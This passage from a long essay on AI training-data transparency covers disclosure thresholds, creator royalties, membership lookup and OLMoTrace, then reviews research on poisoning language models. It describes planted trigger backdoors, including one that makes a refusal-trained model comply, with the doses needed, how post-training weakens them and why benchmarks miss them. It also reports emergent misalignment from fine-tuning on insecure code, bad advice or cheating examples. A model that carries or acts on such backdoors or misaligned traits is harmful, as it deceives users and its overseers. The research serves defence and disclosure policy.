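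The test also works best when readers want similar information. Investors mostly care about a company's finances, but readers of a training data summary include novelists, privacy regulators, safety researchers and business customers. Almost any source could be material to one of them.

Materiality also leaves a lot to the disclosing company's judgment. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied companies' correspondence with the SEC about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called the error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin. An AI developer would have even more room for argument, because it can rarely look up a dataset's effect the way a company can look up an error in its accounts.

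### Paying creators by influence

Some contracts already use influence to divide money. STIM, a Swedish music rights society, licenses songs to AI developers and collects payment both for training and for the music their models generate. It divides the training money equally among the licensed works. For generated music, it wants to pay according to which works influenced the output, and where attribution is unreliable, it pays according to how the works were used in training. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and will initially require monthly analyses from developers so it can evaluate the technology.

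STIM's preferred provider is Sureel, a startup. Developers have to build Sureel's software into training, where it learns data that helps estimate each example's percentage influence on an output, according to *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*. Musicians therefore can't use it to claim money for models that the music-generation companies Suno and Udio trained without it. In June 2026 Warner Music agreed to buy Sureel, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Sureel is supposed to keep operating as a standalone platform, but Warner, which has a large catalog of its own, would own a tool for deciding which rights holders get paid.

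Other music companies, including LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide, still pay contributors based on their share of the dataset, according to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*.

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more precise formula, the Shapley Royalty Share. It measures how much more likely a model becomes to produce a given output when it trains on an owner's data. This effect depends on what other data the model has, so the formula averages it over every combination of the other owners' data. Averaging avoids a problem that arises when two owners have nearly identical data. If sources were only removed one at a time, removing either owner's data would change almost nothing, so neither would get paid. A disclosure rule that used this method would omit both owners.

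The researchers tested this on paintings, logos and text. For text, they pre-trained a model with 410 million parameters on general web pages, then fine-tuned it on different combinations of five sources. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, medical papers also scored well, and Wikipedia had a small positive value. Proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value, meaning they made the model less likely to produce the abstract. The royalty formula replaces negative values with zero.

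The logo experiment shows a limit of any scheme that divides a fixed sum. When the model generated a Coca-Cola logo, the four owners tested (Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google) received nearly equal shares, although none had supplied Coca-Cola logos. Wang and colleagues consider this sensible because it favors nobody. But Vodafone would collect about a quarter of the money set aside for owners for a logo unrelated to its own.

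### Why payment is a different problem

One could still object that paying by influence and disclosing by influence have different aims, and that is largely right. A royalty scheme has to divide revenue in a way that owners will accept, and errors matter less if they average out over many transactions. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that attribution for music payments "need only be fit-for-purpose", because music markets already rely on samples, proxies and negotiated rules. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes a royalty system modeled on YouTube's tool for identifying copyrighted material, and uses attribution as an approximation that takes less computation than retraining the model.

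Disclosure requires information that a royalty scheme can discard. Wang and colleagues expect very small sources to receive tiny, noisy shares, and their method works best with a handful of owners who each have a lot of data. When royalties are being paid, rounding a tiny share down to zero costs its owner a few cents. But the case for disclosing by influence depends on small sources that have large effects. Negative values also matter for disclosure, because a researcher may want to know which data made a model less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

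Payment schemes can also stay private. Cheng and colleagues note that a developer could run a royalty system internally and give access to an auditor at most, so musicians might get paid without the public learning anything about the model.

Some data owners want control more than money or information. OpenMined (2025), in *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, argues that data owners should be able to choose which of a model's answers their data supports. It doubts that influence methods can trace sources after ordinary training, because training adds contributions together. A total of 7, for example, could come from 1 and 6 or from 2 and 5. The comparison is a little unfair because attribution methods use the training data as well as the finished model. Still, OpenMined and Sureel agree that developers should plan for tracing sources before they train a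 model.

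## The case for lookup, access and reasons instead of cutoffs

A disclosure cutoff does little to help a novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book. One book is too small to exceed any size threshold, and her rights do not depend on whether it changed the model. She needs to know whether the developer used it. An auditor may need a sample of the data, and a critic may want to know why the developer chose that data. On this view, regulators should begin with what people are trying to find out. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that AI companies should do the same in their reporting generally, working out who will use a disclosure, and for which decisions, before they choose what to publish.

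### Matching disclosure to its purpose

Judy Hanwen Shen and nine colleagues at Stanford University worked this out in detail for training data in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, from January 2026. They sort transparency into levels according to what the developer hands over:

- **Descriptions** (levels 1a and 1b) are documents about the data. They cover its size, sources and processing, and also how the developer acquired it, under what licenses and consent, and how it paid the people who labeled it.
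- **Membership lookup** (2a) lets someone submit a web page, book or code repository and learn whether it is in the training data.
- **Partial access** (2b) gives outsiders samples, a portion of the data, or the instructions for producing it, such as the prompts behind synthetic text.
- **Full access** (2c) covers the entire dataset for one or more stages of development.

They then match each goal of transparency to the least disclosure that would serve it. Some of their pairings are:

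| What someone wants to find out | Least disclosure needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the data includes any personal information | Description |
| Whether it includes their own name or likeness | Membership lookup |
| Whether the developer used their copyrighted work | Membership lookup |
| Whether the developer complied with licensing law | Description of licenses |
| Whether the data contains questions from a test used to evaluate the model | Membership lookup |
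| Whether the data represents a population | Large random sample or full access |
| Whether the developer paid its data workers fairly | Description of data work |

The EU template and California's AB 2013 require only descriptions of training data. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires membership lookup, although copyright and privacy are two of the main reasons for these laws.

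Google's California statement shows how little a description can tell an author. The statement covers Google's generative AI services, from Ads to YouTube to Gemini, and in it Google acknowledges that datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". That would be true whether or not Google had used a particular novel. Shen and colleagues note a similar problem with food labels in the United States, where more products listed sesame after it became a labeled allergen, because companies risked less by over-reporting it than by leaving it out.

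No row in their table covers someone who wants to know which data made a model behave as it does.

### Looking up a single work

Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court referred several questions to the EU's Court of Justice, two of them about training. In the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the court's adviser considered the two training questions inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. A search of the training data could have settled whether it had.

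The European Commission recommends that providers voluntarily answer requests about unlisted domains, which is the closest EU rules come to a lookup. This option is meant for anyone with a legitimate interest, not only copyright holders. It is unclear whether any provider offers it, because the form's section on scraped data has no field for describing such a service and requests answered privately would leave no public record. No domain lists had been found as of August, so a request is for now the only way to ask about any site.

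Even a willing provider's answers could leave out a lot. Each request names a domain, so a journalist whose article reached the corpus through another website would get a misleading no. Requests also do not cover pages taken from Common Crawl's snapshots.

California considered going further. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes a bill that would have made developers document the copyrighted material in their training data and set up a process for copyright holders to find out whether their work was included. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, stressed in remarks transcribed by CalMatters that it would neither change copyright law nor make developers pay anyone. The bill stalled in committee on 13 August 2026, according to California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026).

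The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the bill. In a post on Techdirt's *ai training* page, EFF's Joe Mullin argued that developers cannot list the copyrighted works they use because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list they could check. Software companies can register code without showing it to the public. In a letter dated 1 June, EFF (2026) added that only the largest companies could afford to attempt compliance, and that copyright holders have already brought more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies in the United States.

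Mullin's objection is strong against making developers catalog copyrighted works in advance. It is much weaker against a lookup, since the copyright holder supplies the work and the developer only has to search for it. The legislature also amended the bill twice after EFF's letter. The lawsuits show that many copyright holders can sue, but an author who can't afford a lawsuit still has no way to check whether a developer trained on their work.

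Elsewhere, lookup is at most a proposal. Geist (2026) recommended in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* that the Canadian government require transparency about the works in training data. In Britain, Phelan petitioned in *Protect creators' rights* for disclosure detailed enough for creators to identify their own works. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice.

### What counts as a match

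A lookup needs a definition of when a work counts as being in the data. The strictest test compares hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's exact contents. The developer hashes each document in the corpus and checks for a match with the submitted file's hash, without revealing anything else in the corpus. But changing a single character changes the hash, so a reformatted copy of the same novel would not match.

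Searching for shared passages allows looser matches and can find republished copies, as Fan and colleagues did with New York Times articles. Searching for shorter passages produces more false matches, since unrelated documents can share a famous quotation or a standard legal clause.

Neither method catches a paraphrase or a translation. Shen and colleagues point out that an inspector who searches for exact wording usually wants to know whether the developer used the work in any form. They cite experiments in which models reproduced text by combining fragments, even though the training data contained none of the text's *n*-grams, the runs of *n* consecutive tokens that such a search looks for. A developer could therefore train on altered versions of a book and truthfully report that a search for its wording found nothing. The experiments also weaken the inference that a model that recites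 a passage saw the whole passage in training.

### Searching an open corpus

Some developers publish their training corpus. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, releases the training data for its OLMo models. Since April 2025 it has also offered OLMoTrace, a tool that compares a model's answer with that data. OLMoTrace finds the longest runs of tokens in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longer and rarer ones, and shows documents that contain them.

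At launch the tool searched about 4.6 trillion tokens within seconds. Ai2 had sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. A program can find them by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries. A related tool, infini-gram, lets people search several open corpora for any phrase.

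Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle to membership lookup, which Shen and colleagues describe as costly. An infini-gram index takes about 7 bytes per token, so one for the invented corpus of 12 trillion tokens would fill roughly 84 terabytes, which is little for a company that can afford to train on so much text. Handling requests and disputes about near matches would probably cost more than storage.

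An OLMoTrace match shows that the passage was in the corpus, but not that it influenced the answer, and Ai2 warns users against treating matched documents as causes. Suppose a model writes that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level, and the tool displays a school's website with the same sentence. Thousands of other pages contain the same fact, so a model trained without the school's site would almost certainly give the same answer.

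Training documents can also influence a model's output without matching its wording. For example, documents about how an AI should behave might lead a model to refuse a request in words that appear nowhere in them. OLMoTrace would then show any other documents that contain phrases from the refusal.

Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* describes how journalists and scholars already study open datasets as stand-ins for closed ones. This is reasonable for web text if the major developers all use much the same material, as Open Future believes. But studying open datasets cannot reveal what a closed developer licensed, commissioned or generated for itself.

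### The reasons behind the data

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even full disclosure of a dataset's contents would not let people hold its developer accountable. They would know what the developer included but not why, so they would have little basis for contesting the decision. He gives the example of web crawlers, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run. Outsiders do not know how these crawlers discover new pages or which pages they fetch first. Research suggests that such choices can overrepresent older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. A list of top domains might show that imbalance, but not whether the developer wanted it, tolerated it or never noticed it.

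The contents of C4, one of the open corpora that Longpre and colleagues studied, don't show why its creators at Google used Common Crawl instead of Google's own crawl. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* reports that they wanted to release C4 publicly, and the legal team restricted them to publicly available material. They then had to filter pornography and hate speech out of Common Crawl.

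Orr's argument implies that developers should record how their crawlers select pages, how they acquired and labeled their other data, how they judged that data suitable, and why they made each choice. He criticizes existing documentation for presenting an improvised process, after the fact, as a neat sequence of steps, which suggests that developers should write down decisions as they make them. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020) had already proposed a version of this, borrowed from software engineering, in which each stage of building a dataset produces its own documents. *Building Better Datasets*, by Orr and Crawford, also includes documentation among its seven recommendations, which are based on interviews with 18 dataset creators.

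The EU form includes very little of this. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate its general approach to selecting that part. But the section on removing illegal content expressly excludes data selection meant to improve the model's capabilities.

For the invented corpus, a candid record would probably be more informative than any cutoff, because it would explain what the 50 million tokens of synthetic documents were for. But candid records would be hard to get. *From Reflection to Repair (2026)* notes that tools for documenting datasets have multiplied while adoption has stagnated. A law could force developers to use them, but developers could comply by writing only "to improve quality". Developers facing copyright suits also have good reason not to write down that they chose a pirated collection because the licensed one was too expensive. And a stated reason,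 like California's item on the data's purpose, would not show whether the data had the intended effect.

### What access would leave out

Lookup helps people who already have a text to search for. In the invented corpus, any author whose book is in the unnamed set could find it. But people outside the company have no copies of the synthetic documents, so they wouldn't search for them.

A random sample would probably miss these documents too. They make up one part in 240,000 of the corpus, so if all documents were about the same length, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 4% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require a sample of roughly 720,000. Separate samples from each phase of training, which Shen and colleagues mention, would work much better if the developer used the documents in a small late phase. Disclosing the prompts that generated the documents would also work much better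 than a random sample.

Full access would leave nothing out, but at 250 words a minute a person would need nearly 70,000 years to read 12 trillion tokens. Shen and colleagues expect complete disclosures to overwhelm ordinary consumers, and want rules that help journalists, academics and nonprofits interpret the data for everyone else.

Publishing everything would also expose people's private information. In DataComp CommonPool, an open collection of images and text from the web, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems (2025)* reports finding credit card and passport numbers, and estimates that at least 142,000 images show résumés. Outsiders could discover this because the collection was open, but identity thieves could find the same information. Supervised access for auditors would reduce this risk. Lookup carries a smaller risk of the same kind, because a stranger could check whether a name appears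 next to a diagnosis and learn something about that person from a match.

Developers would object strongly on grounds of secrecy. xAI is already challenging AB 2013, which requires only high-level summaries, arguing that it destroys trade secrets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 18 November xAI asked an appeals court to reverse a judge's refusal to block enforcement temporarily, and that the court had published no decision by 28 November. An unrestricted lookup would reveal more than a summary, because a competitor could submit pages from thousands of sites and work out which ones the developer used. Requiring proof of ownership and limiting the number of queries would make that harder.

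Even the complete files would not show how the developer trained on them. The developer may have repeated some sources or, as Shen and colleagues point out, given extra weight to minority views to offset a bias in the data. Developers can build that weighting into the training algorithm, which no current transparency requirement covers.

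## How few poisoned documents change a model

Poisoning experiments give the clearest test of whether a source's influence can be out of proportion to its volume, because the researchers know exactly how much data they planted. Earlier work usually measured the poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. If the effect depends on that percentage, a larger corpus dilutes the poison, and influence roughly follows volume share. But the same few documents will remain effective as their share shrinks toward zero if the effect depends on their number.

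### 250 documents at every size tested

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times.

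The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger was a fixed string of characters, and the behavior was to write gibberish after it. Souly and colleagues measured success with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They compared each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

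The backdoor worked with 250 documents at every model and corpus size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. The 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, and this 22-fold drop in share made no visible difference. The backdoor also emerged at about the same stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

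The models grew along with their corpora, and larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could offset some of the dilution of the poisoned documents. The extra runs with half and double the data partly address this. In those runs, the clean data varied fourfold while the model stayed the same size, and the results were still similar.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through its original run, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, with one exception. The backdoor required more examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of data a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters.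 Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data. If so, the number of training steps that include poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned documents.

### Fine-tuning, and how the effect fades

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a much smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, the model still refused. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor required. In a similar test with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German-switching backdoor worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the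 dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The necessary share fell from several percent to less than a tenth of a percent.

The researchers also fitted formulas to these results. For fine-tuning, the required number of poisoned examples grew roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Under the formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a dataset 100 times larger would need only about five more poisoned examples. For the Pythia runs, the best formula did not include dataset size. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data or the fitting method can produce different formulas.

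The number depends on how the developer trains the model. The learning rate, for example, sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. When the researchers raised it by a factor of 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behavior and one way of training, and a different backdoor might take more or fewer.

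Further training on clean data weakens the backdoor. In Pythia, its success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 additional steps, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero.

Training that directly contradicts the backdoor weakens it faster. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that commercial models receive. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. With Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. The test was favorable because the corrective examples targeted the planted behavior. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may not train against it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their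 backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they consider earlier findings inconclusive. In one study they cite, gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In another, backdoors were more likely to survive in large models, but the researchers had added them after pre-training.

### From 260 billion tokens to 12 trillion

The invented corpus of 12 trillion tokens is 46 times larger than the largest in these experiments. If 250 documents were still enough, their 420,000 tokens would make up 0.0000035% of it, or about one token in 29 million.

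The claim that the attack would work on a corpus of 12 trillion tokens is an extrapolation. At 20 tokens per parameter, that corpus would suit a model with 600 billion parameters. Both are 46 times larger than the largest tested, and the number of poisoned documents needed could start to rise before that scale. But the extrapolation would have to be very wrong before volume share became a useful guide to influence. Even if the attack took 100 times as many documents, they would fill only 0.00035% of the corpus.

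### Opinions about products

A backdoor may be unusually hard to dilute because ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the poisoned documents. An opinion about carmakers may be easier to dilute, since the training data contains plenty of other text about cars.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short passages favoring one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The passages made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. For each of 20 questions not in the training data, the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favoring the promoted company or to the same answer with the names swapped.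 An unbiased model would prefer the promoted company about half the time.

Without poisoned data, the largest model showed the preference 52.5% of the time. The rate rose to 63.7% with 0.001% poison and to 71.2% with 0.01%, but another tenfold increase, to 0.1%, raised it only to 71.5%. In the smallest model, 0.001% poison raised the rate by only 3 percentage points.

More poison generally meant more bias, but within any one model a larger share is also a larger amount, so the added bias could come from either. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can estimate the amount of poison and compare models that received similar amounts at very different shares.

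| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Smaller model: share and shift | Larger model: share and shift |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000–280,000 | 65M parameters: 0.01%, +9.5 points | 709M parameters: 0.001%, +11.1 points |
| 520,000–600,000 | 150M parameters: 0.01%, +16.0 points | 1.3B parameters: 0.001%, +11.2 points |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65M parameters: 0.1%, +18.6 points | 709M parameters: 0.01%, +17.6 points |
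| 5.2–6.0 million | 150M parameters: 0.1%, +20.1 points | 1.3B parameters: 0.01%, +18.7 points |

In three of the four rows, a tenfold difference in share goes with a difference of less than 2 points. The exception is the 150-million-parameter model, which shifted noticeably more than the largest model did on a similar amount. The two bottom rows are also weaker evidence than the top one, because the effect seems to level off at around 20 points whatever the dose. The comparison is rough, and model size varies along with the share, but the number of poisoned documents fits the results at least as well as their share does.

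The more important difference from the gibberish backdoor appeared when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned every model to follow instructions, using data without any poison. At the 0.1% dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its bias and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the largest model, the remaining shifts were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points for the three doses, so a hundredfold difference in poison no longer had much effect. If that trend continued to commercial scale, ordinary post-training would erase most planted opinions of this kind. However, Graf and colleagues tested only models far smaller than commercial ones and a single recipe for instruction tuning.

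### Medical misinformation

In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested false claims instead of preferences. They replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

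A passage from the study in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* also gives the dose as a count of 2,000 poisoned articles about vaccines, which made up one million of 100 billion tokens. The result is often repeated as a percentage, but the result alone doesn't show whether 2,000 articles would have had the same effect in a corpus ten times larger. Dilution is more plausible here than for a backdoor, because a web corpus also has plenty of accurate text about vaccines.

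The unchanged benchmark scores still show that a developer who relies on such tests could release a poisoned model without noticing anything wrong. Souly and colleagues also saw little change in the scores of a backdoored Pythia model, which stayed within about one percentage point of the original's on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge.

### When poison lowers general quality

Damage to a model's overall quality is the best candidate for an effect that depends on share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included gibberish or text that switched language. They used larger shares than backdoor studies do, because they wanted to know how much worse a model becomes at predicting normal text. For each poisoned model they trained a clean twin with the same design and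 schedule, then measured the relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, on clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, the results roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage falls as the poison becomes rarer. If the poisoned share of the data drops to a hundredth of its original value, the damage falls to a ten-thousandth when $a$ is 2, to a hundredth when $a$ is 1, and only to a tenth when $a$ is 0.5.

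The simplest theory predicts an exponent of 2. Suppose the model's error on clean text forms a smooth valley, in which a position stands for a setting of the parameters. Training on clean data takes the model to the lowest point, where the ground is level. A little poison moves the end point sideways by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Since the ground around the lowest point is level, a small step hardly raises the error at first, and the rise then grows with the square of the distance. With a single parameter, a shift of $k\varepsilon$ and a valley of curvature $h$ give

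$$\Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,k^{2}\,\varepsilon^{2}.$$

Halder and colleagues prove this for any number of parameters, if the error changes smoothly and the clean model is at a proper minimum.

The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training. An exponent of 1 would be easy to explain, because developers stop training before a model reaches the lowest point of the valley, and on a slope the error changes in direct proportion to a small step. But a smooth valley cannot produce a fractional exponent, either on its slope or at its lowest point, so one of the theory's assumptions must fail. Halder and colleagues suggest that models learn some patterns so slowly that training always stops before many of them are fully learned, and that poison has the most influence on those patterns. Longer training finishes more of the clean patterns but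 also gives the poison more time to act, and the balance between the two can produce a fractional exponent. They present this as a hypothesis about language models, and their exact proofs concern a much simpler regression model.

That simpler model also helps explain when dilution works. Each training example carries information about one feature of the data. If every feature has many examples, clean examples outnumber poisoned ones for each feature, and the poison shifts each estimate slightly, in proportion to its share. If a feature has only a handful of examples, one poisoned example can ruin the estimate, and the total damage depends on how many features the poison hits. The two situations lead to different exponents, 1 and 0.5 in one case the researchers worked out. A similar explanation may apply to backdoors, since a rare trigger is a feature with almost no clean examples.

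The experiments do not show whether share or count drives the loss of quality. All models of a given size trained on the same total number of tokens, so doubling the share also doubled the amount of poison. The case for share comes mainly from the theory, in which clean and poisoned data affect the same parameters in proportion to their amounts. Halder and colleagues also caution that their law may not extend to arbitrarily small shares, so applying it to something as rare as 250 documents is risky.

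### Clean data that makes poison stronger

In all of these experiments, clean data either weakens the poison's effect or doesn't change it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data strengthens the effect.

In the main experiment, researchers told a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists. The experiment relied on an earlier discovery that a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data. After training on these lists alone, the copy never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for users with other names or no name, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.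 Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

The explanation they propose is a matter of contrast. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model has no way to tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to attribute the trait to the task. The clean lists have the same task without German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula for $L$, the fraction of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

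$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

$n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 76%, while adding unrelated data ($q = 0$) leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, the same matched clean data gives an $L$ of 6%.

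The formula therefore predicts a minimum number of poisoned lists, and Clarke and colleagues found one. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor. The same share could produce a strong backdoor in a large dataset and none in a small one. When they fixed the total at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 59% with 30% of the data poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was poisoned. Predicting the result requires both the share and the count. The formula doesn't explain why a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, could learn the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

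The effect also appears without the German-speaking teacher, including for a harmful trait. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on simple tasks, with an instruction that asked for the cheating. They then asked it unrelated questions with the same instruction, and 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When they replaced 80% of the cheating examples with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Using math problems instead of the honest answers did not raise the rate.

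These experiments used small models and fine-tuning, and the researchers have not tested the effect in pre-training. Even so, the results show a problem with any rule that assigns influence to one source at a time. Removing either the 5,000 poisoned lists or the 100,000 clean lists makes the German answers disappear. Measured by removal, each part accounts for all 72 percentage points, so a developer disclosing by influence would have to report a large collection of harmless number lists as one of the most influential parts of its data. Redundant poison creates the opposite problem, because removing half of 500 poisoned documents may change nothing.

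### What follows a count and what follows a share

The evidence that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, is strongest for behaviors tied to a rare trigger. It covers two planted behaviors in pre-training and two in fine-tuning, with the amount of clean data varying by up to a factor of 100. Product preferences in models without instruction tuning also seem to depend more on the number of documents than the experiment's design suggests. For medical misinformation, the published dose is consistent with an effect that depends on either number or share.

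A model's general quality probably depends on the share of poisoned documents, because every clean document helps to repair the damage, but this conclusion relies more on theory than on experiments that vary the share and number of poisoned documents independently. Some planted behaviors also seem to require a minimum share. Clarke and colleagues cite a study of training on people's preferences between answers, in which a backdoor meant to work for any request failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. In another study they cite, a hidden trait almost stopped passing from one model to the next once a quarter of the data came from a model without the trait.

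So data can influence a model far more than its volume suggests, at least when someone has designed it to do so. Because of that limit, evidence about small datasets that developers include on purpose has to come from other experiments.

### Why a size-based summary would reveal neither

If the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents, the amount needed is far too small to reach any size cutoff. In the invented corpus, the naming threshold of 240 billion tokens is about 570,000 times the size of 250 poisoned documents. An attack that depends on the poison's share of the corpus would need more, but could still fall below the threshold. The highest share that Graf and colleagues used, 0.1%, would come to 12 billion tokens, a twentieth of the threshold.

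Lowering the cutoff would do little, because poisoned documents don't come as a separate dataset labeled as poisoned. They could be part of a huge web collection that the developer already names, and a reader would then learn the collection's name but nothing about the poisoned pages.

Developers also cannot disclose poison they have not found. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls comprehensive screening by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive because the datasets are so large. Testing a suspicious subset separately may not help either, since the 5,000 number lists had no effect until the researchers mixed them with clean ones. A developer that did find poison would presumably delete it and train again, or at least try to remove the behavior, so a rule requiring disclosure by influence would seldom reveal any poison.

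If someone discovers that a public dataset contains poison, the names of sources would help customers find out which models trained on it. But the EU's 3% threshold can leave small datasets unnamed, and a backdoor requires only a small dataset. A membership lookup, for checking whether a model trained on a given dataset, would serve customers better.

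## Small datasets that change a model's values and conduct

Developers often add small datasets to change a model's stable tendencies, such as honesty or willingness to refuse dangerous requests. Since 2025, researchers have found that such data can change a model's conduct in ways that would not be expected from its size and subject. Most of the experiments use fine-tuning, a stage in which a few thousand examples may be all the data. The same examples might have much less effect if they were scattered through pre-training data.

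### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

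Two control datasets did not have this effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The second result suggests that the model responded to the apparent intent behind the code as well as to its flaws.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) then extended the finding from code to advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They counted a model as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on any of the wrong sets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did so. After training on bad advice about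 car maintenance, for instance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

In these experiments, a dataset's content matters more than its size, but a general description of the content would not be enough, because a description such as "six thousand questions and answers about car maintenance" fits both the harmless dataset and the harmful one.

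There may be no file of bad answers to describe. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and an automatic grader rewarded the wrong ones.

### Why narrow data has broad effects

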